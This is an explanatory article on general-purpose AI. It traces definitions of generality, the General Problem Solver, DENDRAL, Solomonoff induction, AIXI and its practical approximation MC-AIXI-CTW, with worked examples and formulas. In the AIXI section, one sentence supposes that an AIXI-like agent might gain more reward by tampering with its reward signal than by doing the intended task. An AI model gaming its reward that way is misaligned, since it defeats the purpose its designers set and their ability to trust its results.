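# General-purpose AI: whether one method can handle every type of problem, and what that aim means for safety

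## What "general-purpose" means: problem types, methods and assumptions

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is a long-standing aim of AI research. The goal is a single method that can take on every kind of problem, so that engineers don't have to write a separate program for each. For most of the field's history, its successes were narrow. More computing time would not have let a chess program plan routes or a route planner play chess. Researchers have defined the wider aim in several ways, and the same system can count as general under one definition and narrow under another.

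In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined general-purpose AI as a method "applicable across all problem types" that also works on large and difficult instances "while making very few assumptions". Someone could simply ask such a system to teach a molecular biology class or run a government. The system would learn what it needed from available resources, ask questions where necessary, and start making and carrying out plans, without any engineering specific to the problem. Russell called this the ultimate goal of AI research and said that no such method yet existed.

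The definition has three requirements (all problem types, hard instances, few assumptions), and the first is easy to meet on its own. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, describes a program that looks up every action in a table. Each row holds one possible history of observations and the right action to take after it. The program is a few lines long and doesn't change between problems, so in principle it applies to all of them. But the table for chess would need at least 10^150 rows, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Someone would also have to know the right action for every row in advance, because the program learns nothing and all its knowledge is built in as assumptions.

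Russell therefore counted two kinds of advance as progress towards generality. Methods can come to handle harder problems of a type they already cope with, or they can need fewer or weaker assumptions and so apply to more types. He also said that the evidence that a method is general over some class of problems would be a mathematical proof that it gives optimal or near-optimal results across the class with a reasonable amount of computation, and good performance in practice without changes for each problem.

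### Agents, environments and 192 problem types

Researchers describe problems in a common form before sorting them into types. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The textbook's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can suck up dirt or move left or right. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has perceived. In this case, it sucks up dirt if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

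Whether that policy is good depends on the rest of the problem. Suppose the cleaner earns a point for every clean square at every time step, the layout is known and clean squares stay clean. Then no other policy has a higher expected score. But if the cleaner also loses a point for each movement, the same policy does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares.

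Changing a program's objective can change what counts as its environment. A program built to win at chess needs little more than the current board, but one built to teach chess must keep an estimate of what the pupil understands. The pupil's mind is then part of its environment, though the program cannot observe it directly.

Russell listed the features of a problem that most affect how engineers design an agent for it. The table lists these features and the number of values each can take, and classifies three tasks by them. The classifications follow Russell's examples and the textbook's.

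| Feature | Values | Number | Chess | Driving | Teaching molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | full or partial | 2 | full | partial: other drivers' intentions are hidden | partial: the student's mind is hidden |
| States and actions | discrete or continuous | 2 | discrete | continuous | no clear definition of the actions |
| Other agents | present or absent | 2 | present | present | present |
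| Outcomes and rules | predictable or not; rules known or not | 4 | predictable, known | unpredictable, mostly known | unpredictable, mostly unknown |
| Time pressure | tight or loose | 2 | loose: only the clock runs | tight | tight during a lesson |
| Horizon | short, intermediate or very long | 3 | intermediate: up to about 100 moves | very long: perhaps hundreds of thousands of decisions in one trip | very long |

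Multiplying the numbers gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 192 problem types, and Russell noted that real problems exist for all of them.

The figure is rough, because he offered the list as a minimum and the textbook adds another feature, whether each decision stands alone or affects later ones, which would double the count. The boundaries are also less firm than they look in a table. Chess is not strictly fully observable, because whether castling is legal depends on earlier moves that the board does not show. Medical diagnosis is a single decision if the doctor has a fixed list of symptoms, but a sequence of decisions if the doctor can order tests.

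By 2019 researchers had fairly general methods, with solid theory behind them, for problems that are observable, discrete and predictable and have known rules. The video game StarCraft differs from these problems mainly because a player sees only part of the board, but it is also far larger. A player may have at least 10^50 possible moves at a given moment, compared with about 10^2 in the board game Go. Machines had reached the level of some professional StarCraft players by then, with a fair amount of engineering specific to the game. Russell wrote that for teaching or government, the field had tools to handle each difficult feature separately but no general method to handle them all together.

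### Methods, repertoires and fast learners

People use "general" to mean at least three things: that a method works on many problems, that a single system has many skills, or that a system learns new skills quickly. A machine can have any one of these properties without the others.

Handwriting recognition in the 1990s shows how a general method can produce narrow products. Yann LeCun's team at AT&T Labs improved an existing learning algorithm for neural networks rather than writing rules for finding the loops of an "8". Neural networks are adjustable mathematical expressions that a computer tunes on labelled examples. The same algorithm can learn to recognise letters, stop signs or dogs, but a network trained only on digits recognises only digits.

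AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its two main techniques are lookahead search, which examines possible future moves, and reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through rewards. Both are useful well beyond games, for example in robotics. But AlphaZero itself handles only discrete, observable games with two players and known rules, and Russell judged that its approach would not work at all for driving or teaching.

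A system can have many skills without being general. A telephone can translate, plan a route and play chess because engineers built a separate program for each task. Chollet (2019) explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a task reveals little about the system, because developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used broader abilities to learn it. We cannot infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. A long list of skills is therefore weak evidence of generality until we know how the system acquired them. Chollet did allow that task performance is the right measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants from the system.

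Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, described general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, perform well. Unlike his 2019 definition, this one makes speed of learning central, describes a system instead of a method, covers only what humans can do, and doesn't mention assumptions. A machine with a vast store of built-in human knowledge might meet the 2022 definition but not the 2019 one.

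Other definitions also involve adaptation but add scarcity as a condition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Wang's 2019 definition of intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, the giant chess table would not be intelligent even if someone could build it, because it needs complete knowledge and unlimited memory.

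### General over which range

"All problem types" leaves open which problems count and how much each of them counts. A single formula makes both choices visible. Let E be a set of environments, let V(π, μ) be how well an agent with policy π does in environment μ, and let w(μ) be the weight that μ receives. The agent's overall score is then

score(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The widest range of problems in the literature is every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on some seventy earlier definitions to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest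 program that produces the environment μ. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is purely theoretical and that nobody can apply it directly to a real agent. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the same definition still works as a measure of intelligence with a smaller set of environments.

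The problems that humans handle form a much narrower range. Russell's 2022 definition uses this range, as do most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its limits are vague because what humans can do depends on how many work together and for how long, and Russell's phrase about groups of humans widens the range considerably. The range also doesn't specify how much each task counts, so two people could agree on the list of human tasks and still disagree about which of two systems is more general, if one person cares mostly about science and the other about housework.

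The third option is to state a task distribution, that is, how likely the agent is to meet each problem. Evaluators can then draw test cases from the distribution and average the results. The probabilities in the distribution can decide which system scores higher. Suppose that one driving program completes 99% of trips on dry roads and 40% in snow, while another completes 90% in either. If 1 trip in 100 meets snow, the first program averages about 98%, compared with 90% for the second. If 6 trips in 10 meet snow, the first averages only about 64%. Which program drives better "in general" therefore depends on where the cars will be driven.

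If every logically possible problem counts equally, the no free lunch theorems show that all learners have the same average performance. Any claim that one method is more general than another therefore depends on the range of problems considered and on giving some problems more weight than others.

### What a learner has to assume

Assumptions enter a learning system in two main ways. One is the prior, the weights the learner gives to different hypotheses before it sees any data. For example, engineers might ship a self-driving taxi to an unnamed country with a prior of 0.7 that traffic keeps to the right and 0.3 that it keeps to the left. The taxi's cameras then report an oncoming car on its right, where oncoming cars pass if traffic keeps to the left. Such reports are correct 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the weight on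 left-hand traffic rises to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.89, so one observation is enough to overturn a mild assumption. If the engineers had given left-hand traffic a weight of zero, it would have stayed at zero even after a thousand such cars.

Inductive bias is the wider term for whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Russell's example is a program that has to discover the legal moves in Go by trying them. After a few attempts, it has found that it may play on several empty points but not on top of a stone. These results fit the rule "any empty point is legal", but they also fit "any empty point is legal for the first fifty moves". Most learning programs would choose the shorter rule, and that preference comes from the program's design rather than from the data.

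A bias can also prevent a learner from finding the correct rule. In Go, a player may not recapture a stone if doing so would restore the previous position, so whether a move is legal can depend on earlier positions. A learner that considers only rules about the current board will never find this rule, however many games it sees.

But biases also make learning practical. Networks for image recognition are built to recognize a dog in the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so they don't have to learn it separately for each position. The assumption that position doesn't matter suits photographs, but it would be wrong for a task where the answer depends on position, such as deciding whether a dot is in the left or right half of an image.

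The textbook takes a middle position on how much knowledge to build into a machine. It warns against building in too much with the example of the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and tries to plug the nest anyway, because evolution built in the assumption that it still has the ball and gave it no way to notice otherwise. A machine with no built-in knowledge, however, could only act at random at first. Russell and Norvig therefore recommend some initial knowledge together with the ability to learn, and they expect that, after enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of what its designers put in. On this view, "very few assumptions" means weak assumptions that the agent can correct, and how weak they can be before learning becomes hopelessly slow is open to debate.

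Breadth also makes it harder to specify what a system should do. Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective that they supply, which Russell calls the standard model. This is harmless on a simulated Go board, where winning is the only objective to specify. In his 2022 essay, Russell argued that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly outside such closed worlds, and a general-purpose system would spend most of its time outside them.

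The aim of general-purpose AI raises two questions. Can a method handle a wide range of problems and still make few assumptions? And does widening that range make a system harder to control?

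## 1957–1980: the General Problem Solver and the return to specialised knowledge

The first well-known attempt at a general-purpose method was a program that searched for solutions. In November 1957, at an operations research conference banquet in Pittsburgh, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon read an address he had written with Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field. They claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and forecast that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Russell cites the forecast as an example of how early the field took general-purpose AI as its goal.

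The forecast set no date, but work on a suitable program had already begun. The entry *General Problem Solver* in HOPL, an online history of programming languages, lists a 1957 working paper on a first version. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) to an international computing congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program*.

Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that most of the major early AI programs took on one difficult task, such as playing chess or proving theorems. He had taken part in this history and warned readers that he was also a partisan. The General Problem Solver (GPS) kept its problem-solving procedure separate from the facts about each task, so that one procedure could work on many tasks. Its designers also meant it as a theory of human thinking and compared its behaviour with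 that of people.

### Means-ends analysis

GPS worked with states and operators. In a puzzle, a state is an arrangement of the pieces. An operator, as Anderson (1993) explains, is an action that turns one state into another, and two things define it: what must be true before it can apply, and what it changes. The program's main procedure, means-ends analysis, runs as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if they match.
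2. Pick the most important difference between them, using a ranking of differences.
3. Look up an operator that reduces this difference.
4. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and return to step 1. If they don't, make those conditions a subgoal, run the same procedure on the subgoal, and then apply the operator.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example. Three discs of different sizes sit in a stack on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to peg C one disc at a time, with peg B as a spare, and may never put a disc on top of a smaller one. In simplified form, GPS would need this table:

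| Difference, most important first | Operator | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large disc on the wrong peg | Move the large disc to the right peg | Small and medium discs are both on the third peg |
| Medium disc on the wrong peg | Move the medium disc to the right peg | Small disc is on the third peg |
| Small disc on the wrong peg | Move the small disc to the right peg | None |

At the start all three discs are on the wrong peg, and the position of the large disc ranks as the most important difference. The table lists the operator "move the large disc from A to C", but the other two discs are on top of the large one. GPS therefore sets a subgoal of moving the small and medium discs to B. The most important difference is now the position of the medium disc, which cannot go to B until the small disc is on C. GPS makes that a further subgoal and achieves it with a single legal move.

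The program can then carry out the moves it had postponed. It moves the small disc to C (move 1), the medium disc to B (2), the small disc to B (3) and the large disc to C (4). It then compares the result with the original goal. The most important difference is now the position of the medium disc, which cannot go to C until the small disc is on A. So GPS moves the small disc to A (5), the medium disc to C (6) and the small disc to C (7). Seven moves is the minimum for three discs, according to the textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*.

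### What people had to supply

The four steps don't mention discs or pegs, so a different table should let the same program solve a different problem. George Ernst and Newell tested this on eleven tasks and reported the results in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the tasks included two river-crossing puzzles, measuring water with jugs, a puzzle with three coins, and a monkey that must push a box under some bananas to reach them. GPS also worked on symbolic integration, theorems in logic, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. It solved problems of all these kinds but failed on the remaining task, which was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. No such walk exists, and GPS had no way to prove that.

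This was a wide range for one program in the 1960s, but the problems were small and people did much of the work. For each task, someone had to choose how to describe the states, then write out the goal, the operators and their conditions, a ranked list of differences, and a table linking differences to operators.

Some of this material is the rules of the puzzle, which any solver needs. The ranking is advice on how to solve it, and whoever put the large disc first had already found the main idea of the solution. If the ranking in the table above ran from the smallest disc to the largest, the same four steps would still reach the goal, but in 13 moves instead of 7, because the program would repeatedly put the small disc on C and then have to take it off.

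The description of the states can help the program just as much. Suppose a person describes the monkey's room as three named places, one of them under the bananas. The monkey then has only a few possible actions, and the person has already decided that the colour of the walls and the exact shape of the box don't matter. An earlier paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967), is about such choices.

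GPS therefore met one of Russell's requirements better than the others. It applied to many types of problem without changes to its main procedure, but it relied on strong assumptions about each type, contained in the table and the task description. In this it resembled the chess program that looks up every move, although its tables were vastly smaller.

### Combinatorial explosion and weak methods

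Small puzzles also made it easy to overlook how quickly the amount of search grows as solutions get longer. The three-disc puzzle has two possible first moves and at most three possible moves at each later step. There are therefore at most 2 × 3^6 = 1,458 sequences of seven moves, and a computer can easily try them all. In general, if b operators apply in every state and the solution takes d steps, there are b^d sequences. With 10 operators and 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years. Because of this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, a computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

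AI researchers tried to limit the number of sequences a program had to search by using heuristics, rules of thumb that may help to find a solution but don't guarantee one. If a heuristic reduces ten options to two at each of 20 steps and never discards the right one, only 2^20 sequences remain, or about a million. A program that checks a million sequences per second can search them in about a second. But a heuristic that good usually depends on knowledge of the particular problem.

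In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and made the combinatorial explosion one of his main criticisms. He argued that researchers had failed to appreciate its implications for larger problems, and that the field's discoveries had fallen far short of its promises. British support for AI research shrank afterwards. AI researchers already knew about the explosion, since heuristic programming existed largely to avoid it. Lighthill's stronger point was that success on small problems is little evidence of success on large ones, and the GPS results fit this criticism well.

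Theorem proving had similar problems. In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published resolution, a method that lets a computer draw logical conclusions with a single rule. Researchers soon extended it to answering questions, planning robots' actions and writing programs, and for a time, Newell wrote, theorem provers seemed likely to be central to any general AI system. But they could handle only trivial tasks. They treated all statements alike, regardless of meaning, and there seemed to be no way to give them guidance on solving a particular problem.

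Newell's general explanation for such failures was that methods tend to lose power as they gain generality. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* traces this idea to his article on ill-structured problems, where generality meant the range of problems a method applies to and power meant how efficiently it solves them. He saw every method as an improvement on "generate and test", which produces possible answers and checks each one.

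A padlock with four dials of ten digits illustrates the trade-off. Generate and test may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, a person can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 attempts. This faster method works only if the dials click, while generate and test works either way.

Newell called such general strategies, including means-ends analysis, "weak methods". In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Sacerdoti judged them too weak in practice for any problem of significant complexity. However, the trade-off applies to individual methods, and a program can contain more than one. It also does not specify where a method's knowledge of a problem comes from.

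### DENDRAL and the case for expert systems

The best-known case for specialised knowledge came from chemistry. In the 1960s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and colleagues at Stanford began building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from their mass spectra. A mass spectrum is a record of the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks a molecule apart.

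Combinatorial explosion also occurs in chemistry. Ten carbon and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 structures, while 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319. DENDRAL still searched through possible structures, but it used chemical rules to narrow the search. For example, a rule that a certain group of atoms is unstable eliminates every structure containing that group. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, attributed much of the program's power to the "vast amount of chemical knowledge" that controlled its search and evaluations.

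In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) used DENDRAL to distinguish a problem solver's generality from its expertness. Generality is how broad a universe of problems it can work on, and expertness is how good its answers are and whether it reaches them with reasonable effort. They saw uses for generality but doubted that it often came with superior performance, because "the experts usually are specialists". According to a note in Stanford's archive, they first published the conclusion "knowledge is power" in this paper, three years after a talk on the subject.

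*On Generality and Problem Solving* still aims for a general problem solver. Its abstract proposes a variant of the "big switch" theory, in which a general system consists of many specialised programs and a switch that sends each problem to the right one. Such a system could handle many types of problem expertly, much as a phone has separate apps for translation and chess. But it would not be able to solve a type of problem that none of its programs covered.

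By the mid-1970s DENDRAL had successors, such as MYCIN for medical diagnosis, and a field of "expert systems" grew up around them. It grew partly because of scientific results and partly, by Newell's account, because DARPA, the defence agency that was the main US government funder of AI, kept pressing for practical results. Some researchers declared that AI had moved from search to knowledge.

Newell thought this claim went too far. Knowledge-based programs often still used search, and those that didn't were solving problems that were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. Chess programs were also highly successful by 1975, searching up to a million positions per move. They were carefully engineered for a single game, so they don't vindicate GPS's general approach, but they show that search could be powerful when designers fitted it closely to a task. Newell concluded that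 an intelligent system needs two kinds of search: one through possible solutions, and one through its memory for knowledge to guide the first.

### Could a machine learn the knowledge?

Expert systems had far more knowledge than GPS, but people still had to supply it. Moving from chemistry to medicine meant finding new experts and writing new rules. A program that could learn those rules might have worked well in each subject without new engineering, but few people in AI were working on one.

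The reason was partly institutional. By Newell's account, AI researchers between 1955 and 1965 concentrated on programs that performed tasks, while a separate community in cybernetics and pattern recognition built systems that learned. The split became so complete that in 1971 the organisers of AI's international conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

There were exceptions inside AI. Newell and Simon (1959) took up learning in GPS itself in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*. The DENDRAL group later worked on Meta-DENDRAL, which Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1971) described in *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science*. Its strategy was to reason from data to plausible generalisations and then organise them into a theory. In their retrospective, *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) wrote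 that the project had sought generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. This route differs from the big switch because the general part of the system learns the specialised knowledge.

Newell also kept the original aim. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that he turned increasingly to the limitations that kept GPS and other early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. In his last decade, this work centred on a new system called Soar.

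The record up to 1980 is good evidence against a general search procedure with little knowledge of its task, but much weaker evidence against general-purpose methods as a whole. People supplied the knowledge in both GPS and DENDRAL, and DENDRAL did better because it had more of it. Whether a general method could learn such knowledge for itself was still largely untested. In 2019, Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argued for learning and search over knowledge that people build in.

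## 1964–2015: universal induction and AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a general agent

The General Problem Solver and DENDRAL both depended on knowledge that people supplied. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a method that would learn from data alone. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts how a sequence will continue, whatever its subject. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it into AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. Neither can run on a real computer, but together they are the most developed mathematical theory of what a general-purpose method would do with unlimited computing power.

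### Every program as a hypothesis

A computer can store weather records, text or the moves of a game as a string of bits. Solomonoff treated every program that could print such a string as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousandth and a 20-bit program with about a millionth. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1.

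A program loses all its weight as soon as its output disagrees with the data. Hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite bits lose weight gradually, by Bayes' rule. The forecast for the next bit is a weighted average of the surviving hypotheses' predictions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) connect this scheme with Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

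When the data fit more than one explanation, as with the rules of Go, the preference for short programs decides between them. The table shows how the weights work by following four hypotheses through the alternating string 01010101. It uses invented program lengths and leaves out the infinitely many other programs.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Starting weight | Weight after 01010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
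| Print 0 forever | 4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for each bit | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8,192 |
| Print 01 forever | 6 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 |

The first 1 in the data eliminates "print 0 forever", although that was the simplest hypothesis. The coin hypothesis gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so eight bits reduce its weight by a factor of 256. The two remaining programs fit all eight bits but predict different ninth bits. Since "print 01 forever" is six bits shorter than the other, it has 64 times the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of about 98% that the next bit is 0.

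### Why the mixture learns quickly

The main mathematical result about the mixture is a limit on how much worse it can do than any single hypothesis in it. The usual measure is log loss, which is log2(1/p) bits when the forecaster gave probability p to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if p was 1%. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add. The total loss on a sequence x is therefore log2(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

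The mixture's probability for x is the weighted sum of all the individual probabilities:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For a predictor with weight w, this means M(x) ≥ w × P(x). Taking the logarithm of both sides and reversing the signs gives

log2(1/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/P(x)) + log2(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the predictor's. The mixture therefore loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than the predictor. A 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), so the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that program in total, however long the sequence is.

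In the example above, "print 01 forever" makes no errors and has a length of 6 bits. After eight bits of data, the mixture has lost about 5.97 bits. If the alternation continues, its loss will approach 6 bits but never exceed it. A forecaster who always gives even odds has lost 8 bits by the same point and will have lost 1,000 after 1,000 bits of data.

The argument requires only that some hypothesis in the mixture predicts well, so the future need not resemble the past in any simple way. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) use the same step to prove a related bound for environments that respond to an agent's actions. If the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long, the expected total squared error in the mixture's probabilities is at most K × ln 2. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 over unlimited time, so the errors must eventually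 shrink towards zero.

K here is the Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because hardly any such record can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the theory fixes a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. If a 500-bit program lets a new machine imitate the old one, every string's complexity is at most 500 bits higher on the new machine, because any program for the old machine will run on the new one with those 500 bits in front. Mathematicians call this an invariance theorem. It means that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the mixture's loss.

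A fixed number of bits can still be large in practice. An extra 500 bits hardly matters over a trillion bits of data, but it can make the guarantee worthless for the first few hundred. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out that a suitable choice of machine can give Solomonoff's mixture any distribution over sequences of a fixed finite length. This is a serious problem for the claim that the method prefers "simple" explanations, and several philosophers deny that it is a gold standard for induction. Ebtekar and his co-authors accept that simplicity is relative, and their theorem measures it relative to the information a learner already has.

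### From prediction to action

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent's actions, however, affect both what happens and what it gets to observe. Hutter therefore changed the form of the hypotheses. Each program now takes the agent's actions as input and outputs an observation and a reward, which is a number, after each action. AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce its whole history so far and uses them to plan. If it looks m steps beyond the present step t, its choice of action is

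aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The last sum covers every program that, given all the actions from the first to the last planned one, outputs exactly the corresponding observations and rewards. This sum is the weight of one possible future, and the square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The alternating Σ and max signs average over what the environment might do and choose the best action at every later step. AIXI therefore considers every possible future, weights it by the programs that could produce it, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

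The formula also determines when an agent should experiment. Suppose an agent has pressed only the left of two buttons, which always gives a reward of 0.4. Two programs fit this history. The right button always gives 0 in the shorter program and always gives 1 in the other, which is one bit longer. Their probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. With one press remaining, the right button has an expected reward of only 0.33, so the agent should press the left one. With two presses remaining, pressing the left button twice gives 0.8. Trying the right button first gives a total of 2 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't, because the agent can go back to the left button. That averages about 0.93, so the agent should try the right button. The formula needs no separate term for curiosity, because the agent explores whenever it expects the information to increase later rewards by more than the immediate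 reward it gives up.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes AIXI as a union of decision theory, which already explained how to act in a known environment, and Solomonoff induction, which estimates an unknown one.

### Scoring agents across all computable environments

The measure that Legg and Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* uses the same weights as AIXI. The score of an agent with policy π is

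Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Environments may pay out at most 1 in total, which keeps the sum finite and means that Legg and Hutter didn't have to choose how much near rewards count compared with distant ones.

They illustrated the measure by ranking some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A basic learner that keeps a table of which action has been best rewarded after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment. If an environment gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions, this learner would miss the pattern, but a version that remembers two steps back would find it. Planning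 ahead raises the score further, for example in a playground where climbing a slide brings no reward but the ride down brings far more than resting at the bottom.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank. They thought people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Agents can therefore rank differently on a universal range of problems than on the human range.

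A high score also doesn't guarantee success in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes one at a time. The player keeps each note by answering "yes", but is shot for answering "yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player who has noticed the pattern dies, while a player not intelligent enough to notice it might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter wanted to credit the choice that was best given the evidence, and they used Occam's razor to determine which choice that was. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, although it supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments.

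### What the ideal agent still assumes

AIXI comes closer than any earlier proposal to Russell's "very few assumptions". It works without built-in rules of chess, knowledge of chemistry or a table of operators. It also works without information about which of the 192 problem types it faces, because a program can represent hidden information, other agents and very long horizons.

It assumes that the environment is computable, but only in the sense that a program can compute the probabilities of events. A fair coin meets this condition, even though no program can predict its tosses. Legg and Hutter saw no evidence that the physical universe violates the assumption, and they considered computable environments the largest reasonable range.

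AIXI also needs a reward signal from outside. The theory covers how to maximise this signal but not how to make it reflect what people want. An AIXI-like agent might get more reward by tampering with the signal than by doing the intended task.

The assumption of unlimited computation is much stronger. Finding the shortest program for a string means checking all the shorter ones, but some of those never finish, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually print the string. Solomonoff's mixture can be approached from below by running more programs for longer. AIXI's exact choices are harder to approximate. Meulemans and colleagues note that no computation converges on them, although one can converge on choices that are almost as good.

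Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. It then takes the action of the program whose provable value is highest. There are roughly 2^l such programs, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, in addition to the search for proofs. With l = 100, about enough bits to store twelve letters of text, there are more than 10^30 programs. A machine that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each program for one step.

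### MC-AIXI-CTW: a version that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing both impossible parts. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only hypotheses that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each hypothesis is a tree of prediction rules, and smaller trees get more weight. Context tree weighting (CTW) combines the predictions of a vast number of these trees efficiently and exactly. To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

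The researchers tested it on nine domains, most of them small, without giving it the rules. For eight of the domains, the table shows its average reward per action and how much experience and computing time it needed to get close to the best possible result.

| Domain | Task | Average reward | Actions of experience | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find the goal among four cells that all look the same | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
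| Cheese maze | Find cheese by sensing only the nearby walls | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without a tiger behind it | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit down to listen and stand up to open a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without any useful observations | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 |
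| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's predictable habit | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Play poker with a three-card deck against an optimal opponent | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

The rewards are on different scales, so the rows can't be compared. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The extended tiger game shows how much the tree search helped. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler planner that used the same learned model, the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

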